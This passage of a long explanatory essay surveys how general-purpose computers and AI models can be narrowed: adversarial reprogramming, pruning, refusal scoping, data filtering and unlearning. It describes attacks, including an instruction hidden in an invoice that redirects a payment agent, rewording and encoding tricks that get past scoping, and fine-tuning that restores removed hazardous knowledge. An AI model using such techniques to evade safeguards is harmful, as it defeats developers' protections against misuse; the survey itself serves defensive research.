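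Problems also arise when two programs read the same message differently. Suppose the invoice company requires a clerk's approval for bills over €100. If the program that checks the limit reads "1.250" as €1.25 and the payment program reads it as €1,250, the bill goes through without approval. A procedure can establish whether two programs accept exactly the same messages when the messages form a regular language, but no general procedure can do so for ambiguous context-free grammars or anything more complex.

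### The computer that runs everything except the unwanted programs

Checking a program's inputs protects that program, but the computer it runs on could still run any other program. Doctorow (2011) argues in *The Coming War on General Computation* that nobody knows how to build a general-purpose computer that will run every program except the ones somebody dislikes.

Doctorow argues that a computer is more like a wheel than a car. It is reasonable to ask a lawmaker to ban hands-free phones from cars, because a car without one is still a car, but not to ask for wheels that are useless to bank robbers, because nobody can make a wheel that works only for honest drivers. Lawmakers tend to think of a computer as a car and of its programs as removable features. But a company that wants a device just for playing music takes a complete computer and adds software that stops the owner from running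 anything else, rather than building a simpler machine.

Doctorow gives the technical reason only in passing, by mentioning that computers are "Turing complete". A Turing-complete machine can, with enough memory, carry out any computation that any other computer can. It can therefore run an interpreter, a program that takes another program as data and carries it out. A ban on spreadsheets would have to cover every interpreter that could run one. The computer also could not work out what each new program will do by examining it, because no general method can do that for all programs.

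The parts inside an old baby monitor fixed what it could transmit, so regulators could approve the design and rely on it to stay within those limits. Loading a different program can turn a software-defined radio from a baby monitor into an air traffic controller's transmitter. A company also moves from a special-purpose tool to a general-purpose one when it replaces a program that could only read invoices with a general language model.

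Millions of people nevertheless own computers that refuse unapproved software. Doctorow's own examples include the Nintendo 3DS, a games console that disabled itself if it detected changes to its built-in software, and personal computers that start only operating systems with an approved signature. NZOSS's *The Coming War on General Purpose Computation* adds iPhones. These devices use code signing, in which an approving party digitally signs each permitted program and the device checks the signature before running it.

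A device like this refuses every program that lacks a signature, so it never has to work out what a program does. It also refuses harmless programs that nobody has submitted for approval. Its success is therefore consistent with Doctorow's claim, which was about a computer that runs every program except the unwanted ones. But it counts against the further prediction that banning particular instructions or messages "will be wholly ineffective". A company may not need to recognise what it doesn't want if it can list what it does, and the invoice company can easily list the bank accounts it pays.

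Such locks let the holder of the signing key decide what everyone else may run, and Doctorow reports activists' fears that repressive governments will approve only operating systems that spy on their users. A signature shows who approved a program but cannot guarantee how the program will respond to crafted input. If an approved game has a flaw like the safe's, a doctored saved-game file could make it run something the console's manufacturer never saw.

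How strong a lock has to be depends on what it protects. Copy protection on early software failed partly because a single expert could break it and send the result to everyone else, whereas a ticket machine only has to resist the people standing in front of it. Some designers avoid the problem by keeping the important computer out of the user's hands. The owner of a cloud service, for example, can decide which requests to answer without locking users' laptops. EFF-Austin's *Not a war on computing*, a reply to Doctorow, predicted that storage and heavy processing would move from people's own machines to the cloud, and gave Google's Chromebook laptops as an early example.

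### Making an image classifier count squares

Crafted input can also make a trained neural network perform a task it was not trained for. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) made six networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories count squares instead. They placed a small picture containing one to ten squares in the middle of a larger image and surrounded it with a computed pattern. They assigned the numbers one to ten to the first ten categories, so that an output of "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten.

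Let f be the original network, x the small picture and g(x) the correct count. An algorithm adjusted the pattern θ to achieve

h₂(f(h₁(x; θ))) = g(x)

where h₁ puts the picture inside the pattern and h₂ translates the category into a number. The attackers needed access to the weights to compute θ, but they changed none of them, and one pattern served for every picture. Tested on 100,000 pictures, the six networks counted correctly between 97.6 and 99.99 per cent of the time. With other patterns they read handwritten digits with at least 95 per cent accuracy, but sorted small colour photographs into ten new categories with only 59 to 69 per cent. A network that had received extra training against misleading images was still almost as easy to reprogram.

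Elsayed and colleagues compare these networks to weird machines, but add that the attacker controls only what the network computes and cannot break out into the computer running it. This limit matters less for a model that has tools, as the invoice agent does.

Even untrained networks can be reprogrammed. In the 2018 experiments, most networks with random weights did badly at reading digits, which suggested that training had made reprogramming possible. Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, got much better results from untrained networks by setting some of their internal scaling properly. They also proved that certain simple random networks can be reprogrammed with accuracy as close to 100 per cent as one likes, and that training on some kinds of data can make reprogramming fail. The proofs cover two-layer networks and artificial tasks, so they give little guidance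 about large language models, but they do show that one cannot reliably tell from a network's training task what someone could make it compute. Reprogramming is dual use, since other researchers have applied it to medical images and to predicting whether molecules are toxic.

### Where the analogies fail for learned models

Dullien's analysis needs an intended machine, because without one we can't say what counts as a flaw. The engineers who build a learned model choose its training data and method, but nobody specifies the right output for every input. For example, a picture of squares inside a coloured pattern has no correct label among a network's 1,000 categories of photograph. The network processes that picture the same way it processes a photograph of a shark, and nothing inside it corresponds to the stray 7 in the safe.

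The boundary is harder still to draw in a language model, which accepts any text and which customers are supposed to program by typing instructions. When the invoice agent follows a command hidden in a bill, the model is predicting the next token as usual. An engineer therefore cannot list the model's weird states and prove that they are harmless, as Dullien did for the password program. No grammar separates honest emails from dishonest ones, so the model's input cannot be completely checked either.

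The software around the model can still restrict inputs. The invoice company can define a small state machine in which a bill is Received, then Matched to a purchase order, then Scheduled for payment. Ordinary software can track these states and refuse to schedule an unmatched bill. The model can read the email and pass on only a supplier number, an amount and a date, each in a format that a simple program can check. A hidden instruction to pay someone else will not fit into an eight-digit date. It could still make the model report a false amount, so the software must also check the amount against the purchase order.

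The comparison with knives and laboratories suggests controlling who obtains a dangerous tool. Forge observes that a failure to control an object need not be permanent, whereas people who have learned how to make a weapon will go on knowing it. A model's weights are closer to knowledge in this respect, because they are a file, and anyone who obtains them can give working copies to others. Weights may even be harder to contain than a research paper, since a reader needs expertise to use the paper, while a capable model can supply some of that expertise itself.

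Checks on buyers work best while the developer keeps the weights and sells access through an API, as Urbina's team proposed. The developer can then refuse a customer, close an account, or reserve some capabilities for users it trusts.

The scalpel suggests a third remedy: design a narrower tool. This is difficult with a general-purpose model because it is many tools in one. Coglianese and Crum compare such models to a Swiss army knife, some versions of which have more than 30 tools, and note that many uses of a model are unknown even to its developer. A knife factory can leave out the corkscrew without affecting the scissors, but a model has no separate part for each skill. The ability that lets it write a polite payment reminder also helps it write a fraudulent one. Laws against switchblades work because a police officer can recognise a switchblade, but a model's file does not show which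 of its skills somebody plans to use.

For this reason Coglianese and Crum doubt that one detailed set of rules could cover every general-purpose model, and prefer to make developers and users responsible for finding and managing their own risks. They are more hopeful about detailed standards for single-purpose systems, such as one that classifies tumours. A developer can try to build such a system by training a model for one task, or by leaving dangerous subjects out of its training data. This protects against misuse only where the harmful task requires an ability that the useful one doesn't. A model that designs molecules doesn't need to write computer viruses, so its developer can leave that ability out, but it does need to predict which molecules are poisonous, so its developer can't leave that out.

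## Building a model that can do only one kind of task

In computer security, a restriction can be written as an allow list, which permits only the items on it, or a block list, which forbids only the items on it. The invoice company's register of approved bank accounts is an allow list, and an email filter's list of known fraudsters is a block list. Applied to a model, an allow list would keep the capabilities needed to read invoices and remove the rest, including skills that nobody has thought to test for. A block list would remove specific dangerous capabilities, for instance by leaving virology out of the training data.

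If an allow list omits something useful, such as reading bills in Polish, a clerk will notice when the first Polish bill arrives, whereas a danger missing from a block list may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it. This is a good reason to prefer an allow list for a system with a clearly stated function. But nobody knows how to write an allow list directly into a model's weights, so developers have to approximate one by training a model on the one task alone, cutting a general model down, or teaching a general model to refuse everything else.

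### Why a narrow skill may need broad training

Training a model only on invoices can fail to produce one that reads invoices and does nothing else. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, showed how this kind of training can fail using an artificial puzzle called compositional multitask sparse parity. The network receives a string of ones and zeros. The first few digits are switches, and each switch stands for a fixed set of the later digits. The network must answer whether the digits that belong to the active switches contain an odd or an even number of ones. It isn't told which digits belong to which switch.

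Suppose the later digits are 101111, switch A stands for the first three and switch B for the last three.

| Active switches | Digits that count | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 101 | 2 | Even |
| B | 111 | 3 | Odd |
| A and B | 101111 | 5 | Odd |

A network that has learned A and B separately can combine their answers. For example, if one is even and the other is odd, the total is odd. A network trained only with both switches on has to find all six digits at once. Finding five of them doesn't improve its accuracy, because the parity of five random digits doesn't predict the parity of all six.

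The main experiment had four switches, each standing for four of 64 digits, so the combined task depended on 16 digits. There are 635,376 ways to choose four digits out of 64 and about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the four simple tasks together with the combined one, and 27 learned the combined task within two billion examples, most of them within 200 million. They trained another 40 on the combined task alone, and none learned it within two billion. Networks with one hidden layer instead of two were slower and succeeded less often (19 out of 40). This fits the explanation that the first layer solves the simple tasks and the second combines the answers.

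Reading an invoice may have a similar structure. A model has to recognise words, dates and number formats before it can match a bill to a purchase order, and it could be slow to learn them from invoices alone. But Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle "fairly contrived", and they point out that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad collection of text. The extra material that helped in the puzzle also consisted entirely of parts of the hard task, so the result is an argument for teaching a model the prerequisites of its job, not for teaching it everything.

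### Cutting a general model down

A developer who already has a general model can try to keep only the part that is useful for one kind of task. Pruning deletes components of a network, such as individual neurons (simple processing units), and the developer usually then trains the remaining network on the wanted task to recover lost performance. Distillation trains a new, smaller network to reproduce the large network's output probabilities.

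To choose neurons for pruning, Michaud and colleagues measured how much each one mattered to the wanted task:

s = |average error with the neuron − average error without it|

They deleted the neurons with the lowest s first. For large models, where testing every neuron would take too long, they estimated s instead.

The first comparison of the methods used handwritten digits, with the even digits as the narrow task. The general network had two layers of 1,200 neurons and classified 98.7 per cent of test digits correctly, and each small network had to reach 97 per cent. For a given number of neurons, pruning needed fewer training examples than distillation or training from scratch. Only pruning consistently reached the target with fewer than 25 neurons.

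For language models, the narrow task was predicting Python code. The team pruned Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, and compared the results with models trained from scratch or distilled from the larger Llama 3.1 8B. For a given size and amount of Python data, the pruned models did substantially better, although the team calls this finding tentative because it did not fully tune each method. The pruned models also had the advantage of Llama's general pretraining, while the other models started from random weights. Many developers can get the same advantage, however, by downloading a general model.

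These results show that pruning makes a good small model, but not that it makes a narrow one. Michaud and colleagues did not test what their digit and Python models could still do outside the chosen task, a limitation they acknowledge. The Python experiment also gives reason to doubt that the models were narrow, because after moderate retraining, models that had lost neurons at random did as well as models that had lost the neurons least important to Python. The method had evidently not separated Python neurons from the others.

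A common explanation is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so each neuron has to represent several. Ordinary training also doesn't reward a network for keeping its skills separate. Using the parity puzzle, the team trained networks on two unrelated families of tasks, then pruned them to keep the combined task of one family. Even after they pruned as much as that task allowed, a little retraining often recovered some performance on the other family's combined task. How much it recovered varied with the random numbers each network started from.

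Another round of training on the wanted task solved this problem, at least in the network they examined most closely. During this round they added a penalty to the error:

R = Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θᵢ²)

Here g runs over the neurons and θᵢ are the weights attached to each. The penalty pushes whole neurons towards zero, whereas an ordinary penalty would shrink all the weights a little. After applying it, the team could not recover the unwanted task at any level of pruning. On Llama, however, plain pruning followed by retraining seemed more efficient, so they used that for the comparison with distillation. The Python models therefore came from the procedure that had often failed to remove unwanted skills in the puzzle.

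### Finding the parts a skill depends on

More recent work on other components of language models seems at first to contradict this picture. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, studied attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier parts of a text. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 of them. Finding the five most important heads for mathematics by testing them all, removing the worst loss and starting again would take 5,120 evaluations. The team instead switched off many heads at once in different combinations and fitted the equation

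y = Φx + ε

where y holds the model's test scores, Φ records which heads were off in each test, x is the effect of each head and ε is everything the equation misses. Because they assumed that only a few heads matter much, they could look for a solution in which most of x is zero, and 100 evaluations were enough.

Switching off the five heads that this method found lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on school mathematics problems by 41 percentage points, but lowered its average on general tests by only one point. In a Qwen model of similar size, the mathematics score fell by 60 points. The effect on programming scores varied more, from 7 points in the smallest Llama model to 49 in the smallest Qwen model.

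The two studies are compatible. Michaud and colleagues compared their pruned models after retraining, whereas Bair and colleagues measured the damage before any repair. More importantly, the five heads are necessary for mathematics but not sufficient. When Bair and colleagues kept the heads for a task and switched off most of the others, the model did quite poorly even at that task. Their method can therefore help with a block list, where the aim is to break one named skill, but an allow list would require finding everything that the wanted skill uses.

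Some parts of a model are used in nearly every task. Switching off a single attention head in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B lowered its scores by 81 points in mathematics, 63 in programming and 38 on general tests, and the model often repeated one sentence over and over. A model built only to read invoices would have to keep such "universal heads", so they would still support any other skill that relies on them.

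Dangerous knowledge was harder to isolate than arithmetic. On a test of hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, Bair and colleagues found only weak localisation in the 8B model and could not lower the score much. In two smaller Llama models, switching off one head reduced the score to chance, but it did the same on a test of ordinary academic knowledge in the same multiple-choice format. The head probably helps the model answer multiple-choice questions, and the hazardous knowledge may still be intact.

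In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) treat a skill as a pattern of small changes spread over many layers, not as the work of particular components, and train a small set of extra weights to undo it. The training makes the model equally likely to choose a right and a wrong answer on the target task, with a penalty for disturbing its handling of ordinary text. On Llama 3.2 1B, this lowered accuracy on the target tasks by between 20 percentage points (translation) and 43 (working out which of two people a sentence refers to). The average score on 24 varied tasks, 0.50 before the change, stayed between 0.47 and 0.50. The method spares other skills well, but a 20-point loss leaves much of the model's translation ability. A model that is equally likely to choose "bonjour" and "adios" as the French for "hello" may also know plenty of French.

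Removing skills one at a time this way would never produce a model that can only read invoices. Each removal needs a test for that skill, so skills that nobody has named would remain.

### Teaching a model to refuse everything else

Most companies that want a narrow assistant leave the model's skills alone and try to make it decline other requests, which is known as scoping. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, a study from IBM Research, compared several ways to do this:

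- **Prompting** adds an instruction to answer only requests of the wanted kind and otherwise to reply "I cannot answer that."
- **Fine-tuning** trains the model on example answers to wanted requests and on that refusal for all others.
- **Preference learning** shows the model both an answer and a refusal to each request, and trains it to prefer the appropriate one.
- **Circuit breakers** disrupt the model's internal activity on unwanted requests, so that its output turns into gibberish such as "TV TV TV".
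- **A probe** is a small separate classifier that reads the internal activity of an unchanged model and decides whether to accept the request.

Circuit breakers change a model's internal activity on unwanted requests so that the model can no longer use it to form an answer. Let r be the internal activity on a request before training and r′ the activity afterwards. For unwanted requests, the training minimises max(0, cos(r, r′)), which turns the activity until it is at right angles to its old direction. For wanted requests, it minimises ‖r′ − r‖², which keeps the activity where it was.

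In one test, a Mistral model with 7 billion weights had to accept six kinds of language task, such as summarising and judging the sentiment of a review. The training examples of unwanted requests were all mathematics problems and small programs to work through. Yunis and colleagues also tested kinds of request that were absent from the training, such as biology questions and recipes. The table gives the percentage of requests that the system refused. A perfect system would refuse 0% of the six accepted kinds, 100% of the unwanted kinds used in training and 100% of the unwanted kinds absent from it.

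| Method | Wanted tasks | Mathematics and programs | Unwanted requests of new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 10 | 70 | 42 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 95 | 28 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 100 | 54 |
| Circuit breakers | 10 | 100 | 79 |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7 | 100 | 54 |
| Probe | 19 | 100 | 91 |

The last column matters most for an allow list, which is meant to cover requests nobody foresaw. Fine-tuning did worst there because it had taught the model to refuse only mathematics and programs, instead of everything except language tasks. It improved greatly when the unwanted examples were more varied, and Yunis and colleagues recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe if a developer can collect such examples. Circuit breakers worked better with a narrow set of examples, but small changes in the length of training could greatly change their performance.

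The researchers also attacked the scoped models by adding a second instruction that contradicted the first, encoding the request in a different alphabet, or having another model reword it until it got through. Circuit breakers and the probe generally resisted these attacks best, though the probe again rejected many legitimate requests. Fine-tuning and preference learning had changed the model's internal activity only towards the end of the prompt, which may be why they were easier to bypass. Yunis and colleagues concluded that "none of these methods are even close to perfect".

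Larger and newer models follow a scoping prompt better, but mainly when the user doesn't disguise the request. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, gave 20 open models 21 narrow roles, each with a detailed prompt listing what to answer and what to refuse. They asked exam questions from unrelated subjects, first plainly and then reworded by another model to look like part of the job. In English, the largest Qwen 3 model accepted 99 per cent of proper requests and refused 99 per cent of the plain off-topic questions, but only 29 per cent of the disguised ones. Llama 3.3 70B refused 70 per cent of the plain questions and 4 per cent of the disguised ones. A Mistral model refused 76 per cent of the disguised questions, but also 27 per cent of proper requests. The bank's chatbot would face the same difficulty if a customer presented her tenancy dispute as a question about a "deposit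 account".

Adding prompts that direct the model back to its role produced large gains, up to 41 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. Lei and colleagues got little benefit from activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs. *Steering to Say No* (2026) reports better results in models that handle images as well as text, where steering balanced correct and mistaken refusals better than the rival methods tested. How well steering works may therefore depend heavily on the model and on how developers apply it.

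Another option is a gate that learns only from examples of wanted requests, so that nobody has to guess what else users will ask. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, break a model's activity at each layer into recognisable features and record which features tend to follow which in the next layer. A request that produces unusual sequences is probably out of scope. The gate was weaker when wanted and unwanted requests were similar, and a bank would need it to tell such requests apart. With a 2-billion-weight model, it did badly on a set of 150 narrowly defined purposes, including banking queries and login problems, because many of them activated the same features.

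All these methods leave the model able to do the work it declines. Prompts, probes and gates do not change its weights. In the IBM study, fine-tuning, preference learning and circuit breakers stored their changes in an adapter, a small set of weights added to the original ones. Anyone who has a copy of the model can leave the adapter out. Scoping therefore changes mostly the model's propensities rather than its capabilities. That is often good enough for a chatbot on the bank's own server, where the customer cannot reach the weights and a failure usually produces an off-topic poem or an unreliable legal opinion. It is a poor defence for the invoice agent, because a fraudster can make money by finding wording that gets past it.

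### Bounded services and the pull towards agents

Developers who can build narrow systems may still not want to. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that society could get the benefits of very advanced AI from a large collection of services, each limited to one kind of job, such as translating or designing spacecraft. Some services would develop new ones as people asked for them, so the collection could become as capable as an artificial general intelligence (AGI) without any single system that improves itself and pursues its own goals.

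Drexler's case rests partly on demand. Customers pay for results such as a translated contract, and no one service needs every competence, so a self-directed general agent would add risk without "compelling value". Separate services are also easier to test, and one can check another's work. Drexler lists ways to constrain a system that work even if nobody understands its internals:

- limiting the information it receives
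- distilling it into a smaller model
- returning it to a saved state so that it retains nothing
- training specialists on selected material and combining them

Translation is Drexler's main example of a safe service. The task is "bounded" because it starts with one text and ends with another, but the system's knowledge isn't, since on Drexler's account the best translator would know a great deal of psychology, history and chemistry. Drexler expects that optimising such a system for quality and efficiency would direct all its computation to translating. That may be true of its behaviour in normal use, but a model that understands chemistry well enough to translate any textbook has a latent capability that somebody could try to draw out.

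The best-known argument against relying on such tools is older than Drexler's report. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, was answering Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed AI that works out the options and displays them for a person to choose from, as Google Maps does with routes. Gwern replies first that people want outcomes and not advice: a driver would rather arrive than receive directions. A person in the loop also limits speed. If human decisions take up a share h of the total time, then even an infinitely fast AI can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most

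1/h

If a clerk's approval takes up half the time needed to pay a bill, improving the agent can at most double the pace. As AI improves, the person may also stop adding anything useful. According to Gwern, from around 2007 the human partner in "advanced chess", where people and programs play as a team, increasingly lost games through mistakes.

Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which examples to study, run experiments and learn from the results will outperform one that learns from a fixed set of data. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves but became superhuman only by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always imitate a tool by taking no action, so with enough training it should never do worse than the tool.

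This last point covers performance but not risk. An invoice agent that refrains from paying strangers may do its job as well as one that cannot pay them, but it can be tricked into paying them. The AlphaGo example is evidence for building agents but not for making them general, since AlphaGo could only play Go. Gwern makes a strong case that competition will favour systems that act, but a weaker case that each system must be able to do everything. Drexler's scheme allows agents with bounded tasks, so the two disagree less than their titles suggest. Drexler even expects that somebody will build AGI unless others actively prevent it, because many people want to and advanced services would make it easier.

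Developments since then have partly supported both. AI companies now build agents deliberately. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book on AI risk, says they do this because users want agents and it makes business sense. But Shaheen and Mendelson observe that companies often restrict each agent to one domain, for reliability and cost, instead of deploying a single general assistant. From the outside, a company with separate agents for invoices, travel and customer complaints looks much like Drexler's collection of services.

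The resemblance does not extend to the model. Michaud and colleagues note that developers usually make a specialised model by fine-tuning a general one, and that the best system in any field tends to be good at most others. A general model spreads its training cost over many uses, and the parity puzzle suggests that training on a broad range of tasks may sometimes be the quickest way to teach a narrow skill. The invoice agent and the travel agent may therefore run on identical weights and differ only in their prompts, tools and logins.

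Gwern's argument about speed applies more to some of these boundaries than others. A program that compares an account number with an approved list takes a fraction of a second, so a company gains almost nothing by removing it. The clerk who approves payments takes minutes or hours, so competition is most likely to lead companies to remove that safeguard.

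## Withholding training data so that a capability is not learned

Removing a dangerous skill from a finished model is difficult, so a developer may prefer to keep the model from learning it in the first place. They can do this by data filtering, which means leaving material on the subject out of the training data. Developers filter mainly in pretraining because models acquire most of their core knowledge then, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes.

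Filtering training data works as a block list, removing chosen subjects and keeping everything else. It suits a subject such as how to make a virus spread more easily, which few users need and which a model could learn only from a recognisable body of text.

### Sorting the documents

Nobody can read a whole pretraining collection, so software has to sort it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered about 410 million web documents. They wanted to remove biology that is fairly harmless in itself but close to what a maker of biological weapons would need to know. The work took four steps:

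1. They obtained examples, mainly scientific papers that experts had already sorted into hazardous and ordinary biology.
2. A large language model picked out technical terms from the hazardous papers, which gave a list of 6,178.
3. A text search kept every document that contained fewer than two of these terms. About 92 per cent of the collection passed.
4. A small language model, trained on some 198,000 labelled documents, gave each remaining document a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be hazardous.

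The developer then has to choose a threshold above which to discard a document. In the last stage of pretraining, a threshold of 0.5 removed 2 per cent of the documents and a threshold of 0.0105 removed 5 per cent. Two ratios describe the choice:

recall = hazardous documents removed ÷ all hazardous documents

precision = hazardous documents removed ÷ all documents removed

Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. In tests, the text search alone had a recall of 98 per cent and a precision of 44 to 58 per cent, so about half of the documents it flagged were harmless. More than a third of the test documents were hazardous, compared with a far smaller share of web pages, so the proportion of harmless documents among those removed from the real collection was probably higher.

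A filter that misses hazardous text leaves the model something to learn from, but one that removes too much also takes out ordinary biology that a student or a vaccine researcher might ask about. O'Brien and colleagues chose to err towards removing too much. Their filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation used in training.

### What the filtered models knew

The team trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. A "strong" filter discarded everything the text search caught. A "weak" filter did the same for most of training, but in the last stage it used the scores to keep some harmless documents that the search had caught.

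Three other models had all correctly answered the same 32 per cent of questions in a standard test of hazardous biology when shown only the four options, not the question. So O'Brien and colleagues dropped those questions from one version of the test. In another, they hid the options and checked which answer the model gave the highest probability. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 25 on the first three tests.

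| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General academic knowledge | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, and their general skill hardly changed. But even the unfiltered model had learned little hazardous biology, so there was little for the filter to prevent. The experiment does not show how well the same filter would work on a much more capable model.

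Filtering also did not stop the models from using hazardous facts supplied in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breakers, which scramble a model's internal activity on chosen subjects, largely prevented this, but no defence withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could also read it without the model. However, a stronger model could explain the paper to a beginner.

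Filtering seems able to prevent a capability that depends on knowledge, but it seems a poor way to change a propensity, such as a tendency to be abusive. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to trick into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no special facts to be abusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that filtering is more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

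The team also tried teaching the models false biology during the last stage of training. This gave no clear benefit over filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions.

### Why unlearned skills come back

The main alternative to withholding data is unlearning, in which a developer trains a finished model further to remove something it knows. A common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards a random pattern and is designed to keep its activity on other text unchanged.

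Unlearning can make a model look ignorant of material it still knows. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used RMU, an unlearning method, to lower Llama 3.1 8B's score on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 57.6 to 28.7 per cent. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the material it was supposed to forget and tested it on the other fifth. The score rose to 54.6 per cent. They had chosen the two parts to share as little information as possible, so the model can hardly have learned the answers from the retraining and must have kept most of them.

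Xiao and colleagues explain this by the geometry of a model's internal activity, which varies mostly along a few directions that many texts have in common. Unlearning mainly changes the activity along these dominant directions. Since the retraining material uses them too, it quickly pushes the activity back. They derive an approximate formula for how much of the change along direction k the retraining reverses:

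recovery of k ≈ 1 − exp(−c σₖ² T)

Here σₖ² is the variance of the activity along that direction, T is the number of training steps and c is a positive constant. If cT equals 1, a direction with a variance of 4 recovers by 98 per cent and one with a variance of 0.04 by only 4 per cent. In the measurements, the dominant directions often recovered by more than 90 per cent.

The formula suggests making the change along the minor directions instead. With the best version of this method, retraining raised the cybersecurity score only from 25.9 to 31.6 per cent. Unlearning may therefore not always be so fragile, although Xiao and colleagues compared their method only with other unlearning methods, not with filtering.

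*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that even fine-tuning on harmless data can restore unlearned material. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles, circuit breakers soon stopped working, but the filtered models did not gain the withheld knowledge. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on old invoices could therefore undo a safeguard based on unlearning without knowing that the model had one.

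Tamper resistance is the amount of data and computing it takes to restore a capability that a developer removed or never let the model learn. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred training steps, where each step adjusts the weights once. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by training them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text. The filtered models resisted tampering better than models with circuit breakers in all but one kind of attack, and they withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning.

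### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents is imprecise, because a news story about farming may have one sentence on disease. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured this using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their document filter marked 18 per cent of a web collection as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. About 77 per cent of all documents contained some medical tokens. Discarding whole documents therefore removes a lot of harmless text and still leaves some medical text in the training data.

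Their alternative labels each token separately. The classifier uses the words on both sides, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. The method has two versions, and neither trains the model to predict the medical tokens. Masking leaves those tokens in the model's input, while removal replaces them with a blank marker. Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens filtered from 3 to 50 per cent and found that, for the same reduction in medical knowledge, filtering tokens did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than filtering documents.

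To see how the effect changes with size, they trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and calculated

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well

The slowdown grew with model size. For the largest model, it was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. An unfiltered model would have predicted medical text as well as the token-removal model after training with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing. When asked how adults get botulism, a form of food poisoning, the model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

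This trend is encouraging, but 1.8 billion weights is small for a current model. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse, because very capable models could learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses or from examples in a prompt. When they switched some of the classifier's labels at random, even a low error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold for removing text, though this somewhat weakens the model's other skills. Filtering also has to begin early, since starting it 40 per cent of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

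A model trained without data on a subject might fail to recognise questions about it that it should refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and rarely refused anything else. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

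### Leaving viruses out of protein models

Biologists use smaller, specialised models whose developers usually publish the weights. A protein language model learns to fill in hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a text model learns to predict words. It can then help predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Those predictions are useful for making vaccines, but they could also help someone make a virus more dangerous.

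In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Their strictest filter left out all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8 per cent of the collection. A database already records which organism each protein comes from, so they didn't need a classifier to identify the viral ones.

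Filtering changed the models' prediction error on non-viral proteins by at most 0.008 nats at any model size. It raised the error on viral proteins, especially in larger models. At 650 million weights, the strictest filter added 0.161 nats, compared with 0.102 for a filter that removed only the proteins of viruses that infect humans.

The models' predictions about mutations showed the same pattern. Maiwald and colleagues measured how well each model's ranking of mutations matched laboratory results, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The table shows the improvement from the smallest model to the largest when the filter removed all viral proteins but kept their non-viral relatives.

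| Proteins | Unfiltered models | Filtered models |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | +0.196 | +0.071 |
| Non-viral | +0.232 | +0.231 |

The filtered models gained almost as much as unfiltered ones on ordinary proteins, but only about a third as much on viral proteins. In the largest model, most of this loss was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions for the influenza family hardly changed. A filter can therefore look effective on average but do little about the virus that most worries a developer. The team measured how well the models made predictions and did not test whether filtering made it harder to cause harm.

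Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. Maiwald and colleagues put the computing cost at $47 to $79 for the largest model. At the same hourly price, the cost is about $15 for the model with 650 million weights and less than 15 cents for the two smallest. These figures exclude the cost of finding the data, but most of the relevant protein sequences are public.

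An attacker needed a smaller share of the original amount of training data to undo the filter in larger text models, but a larger share in larger protein models. Part of the reason may be that Rathi and Radford trained their larger text models on more data, while Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of every size on the same amount.

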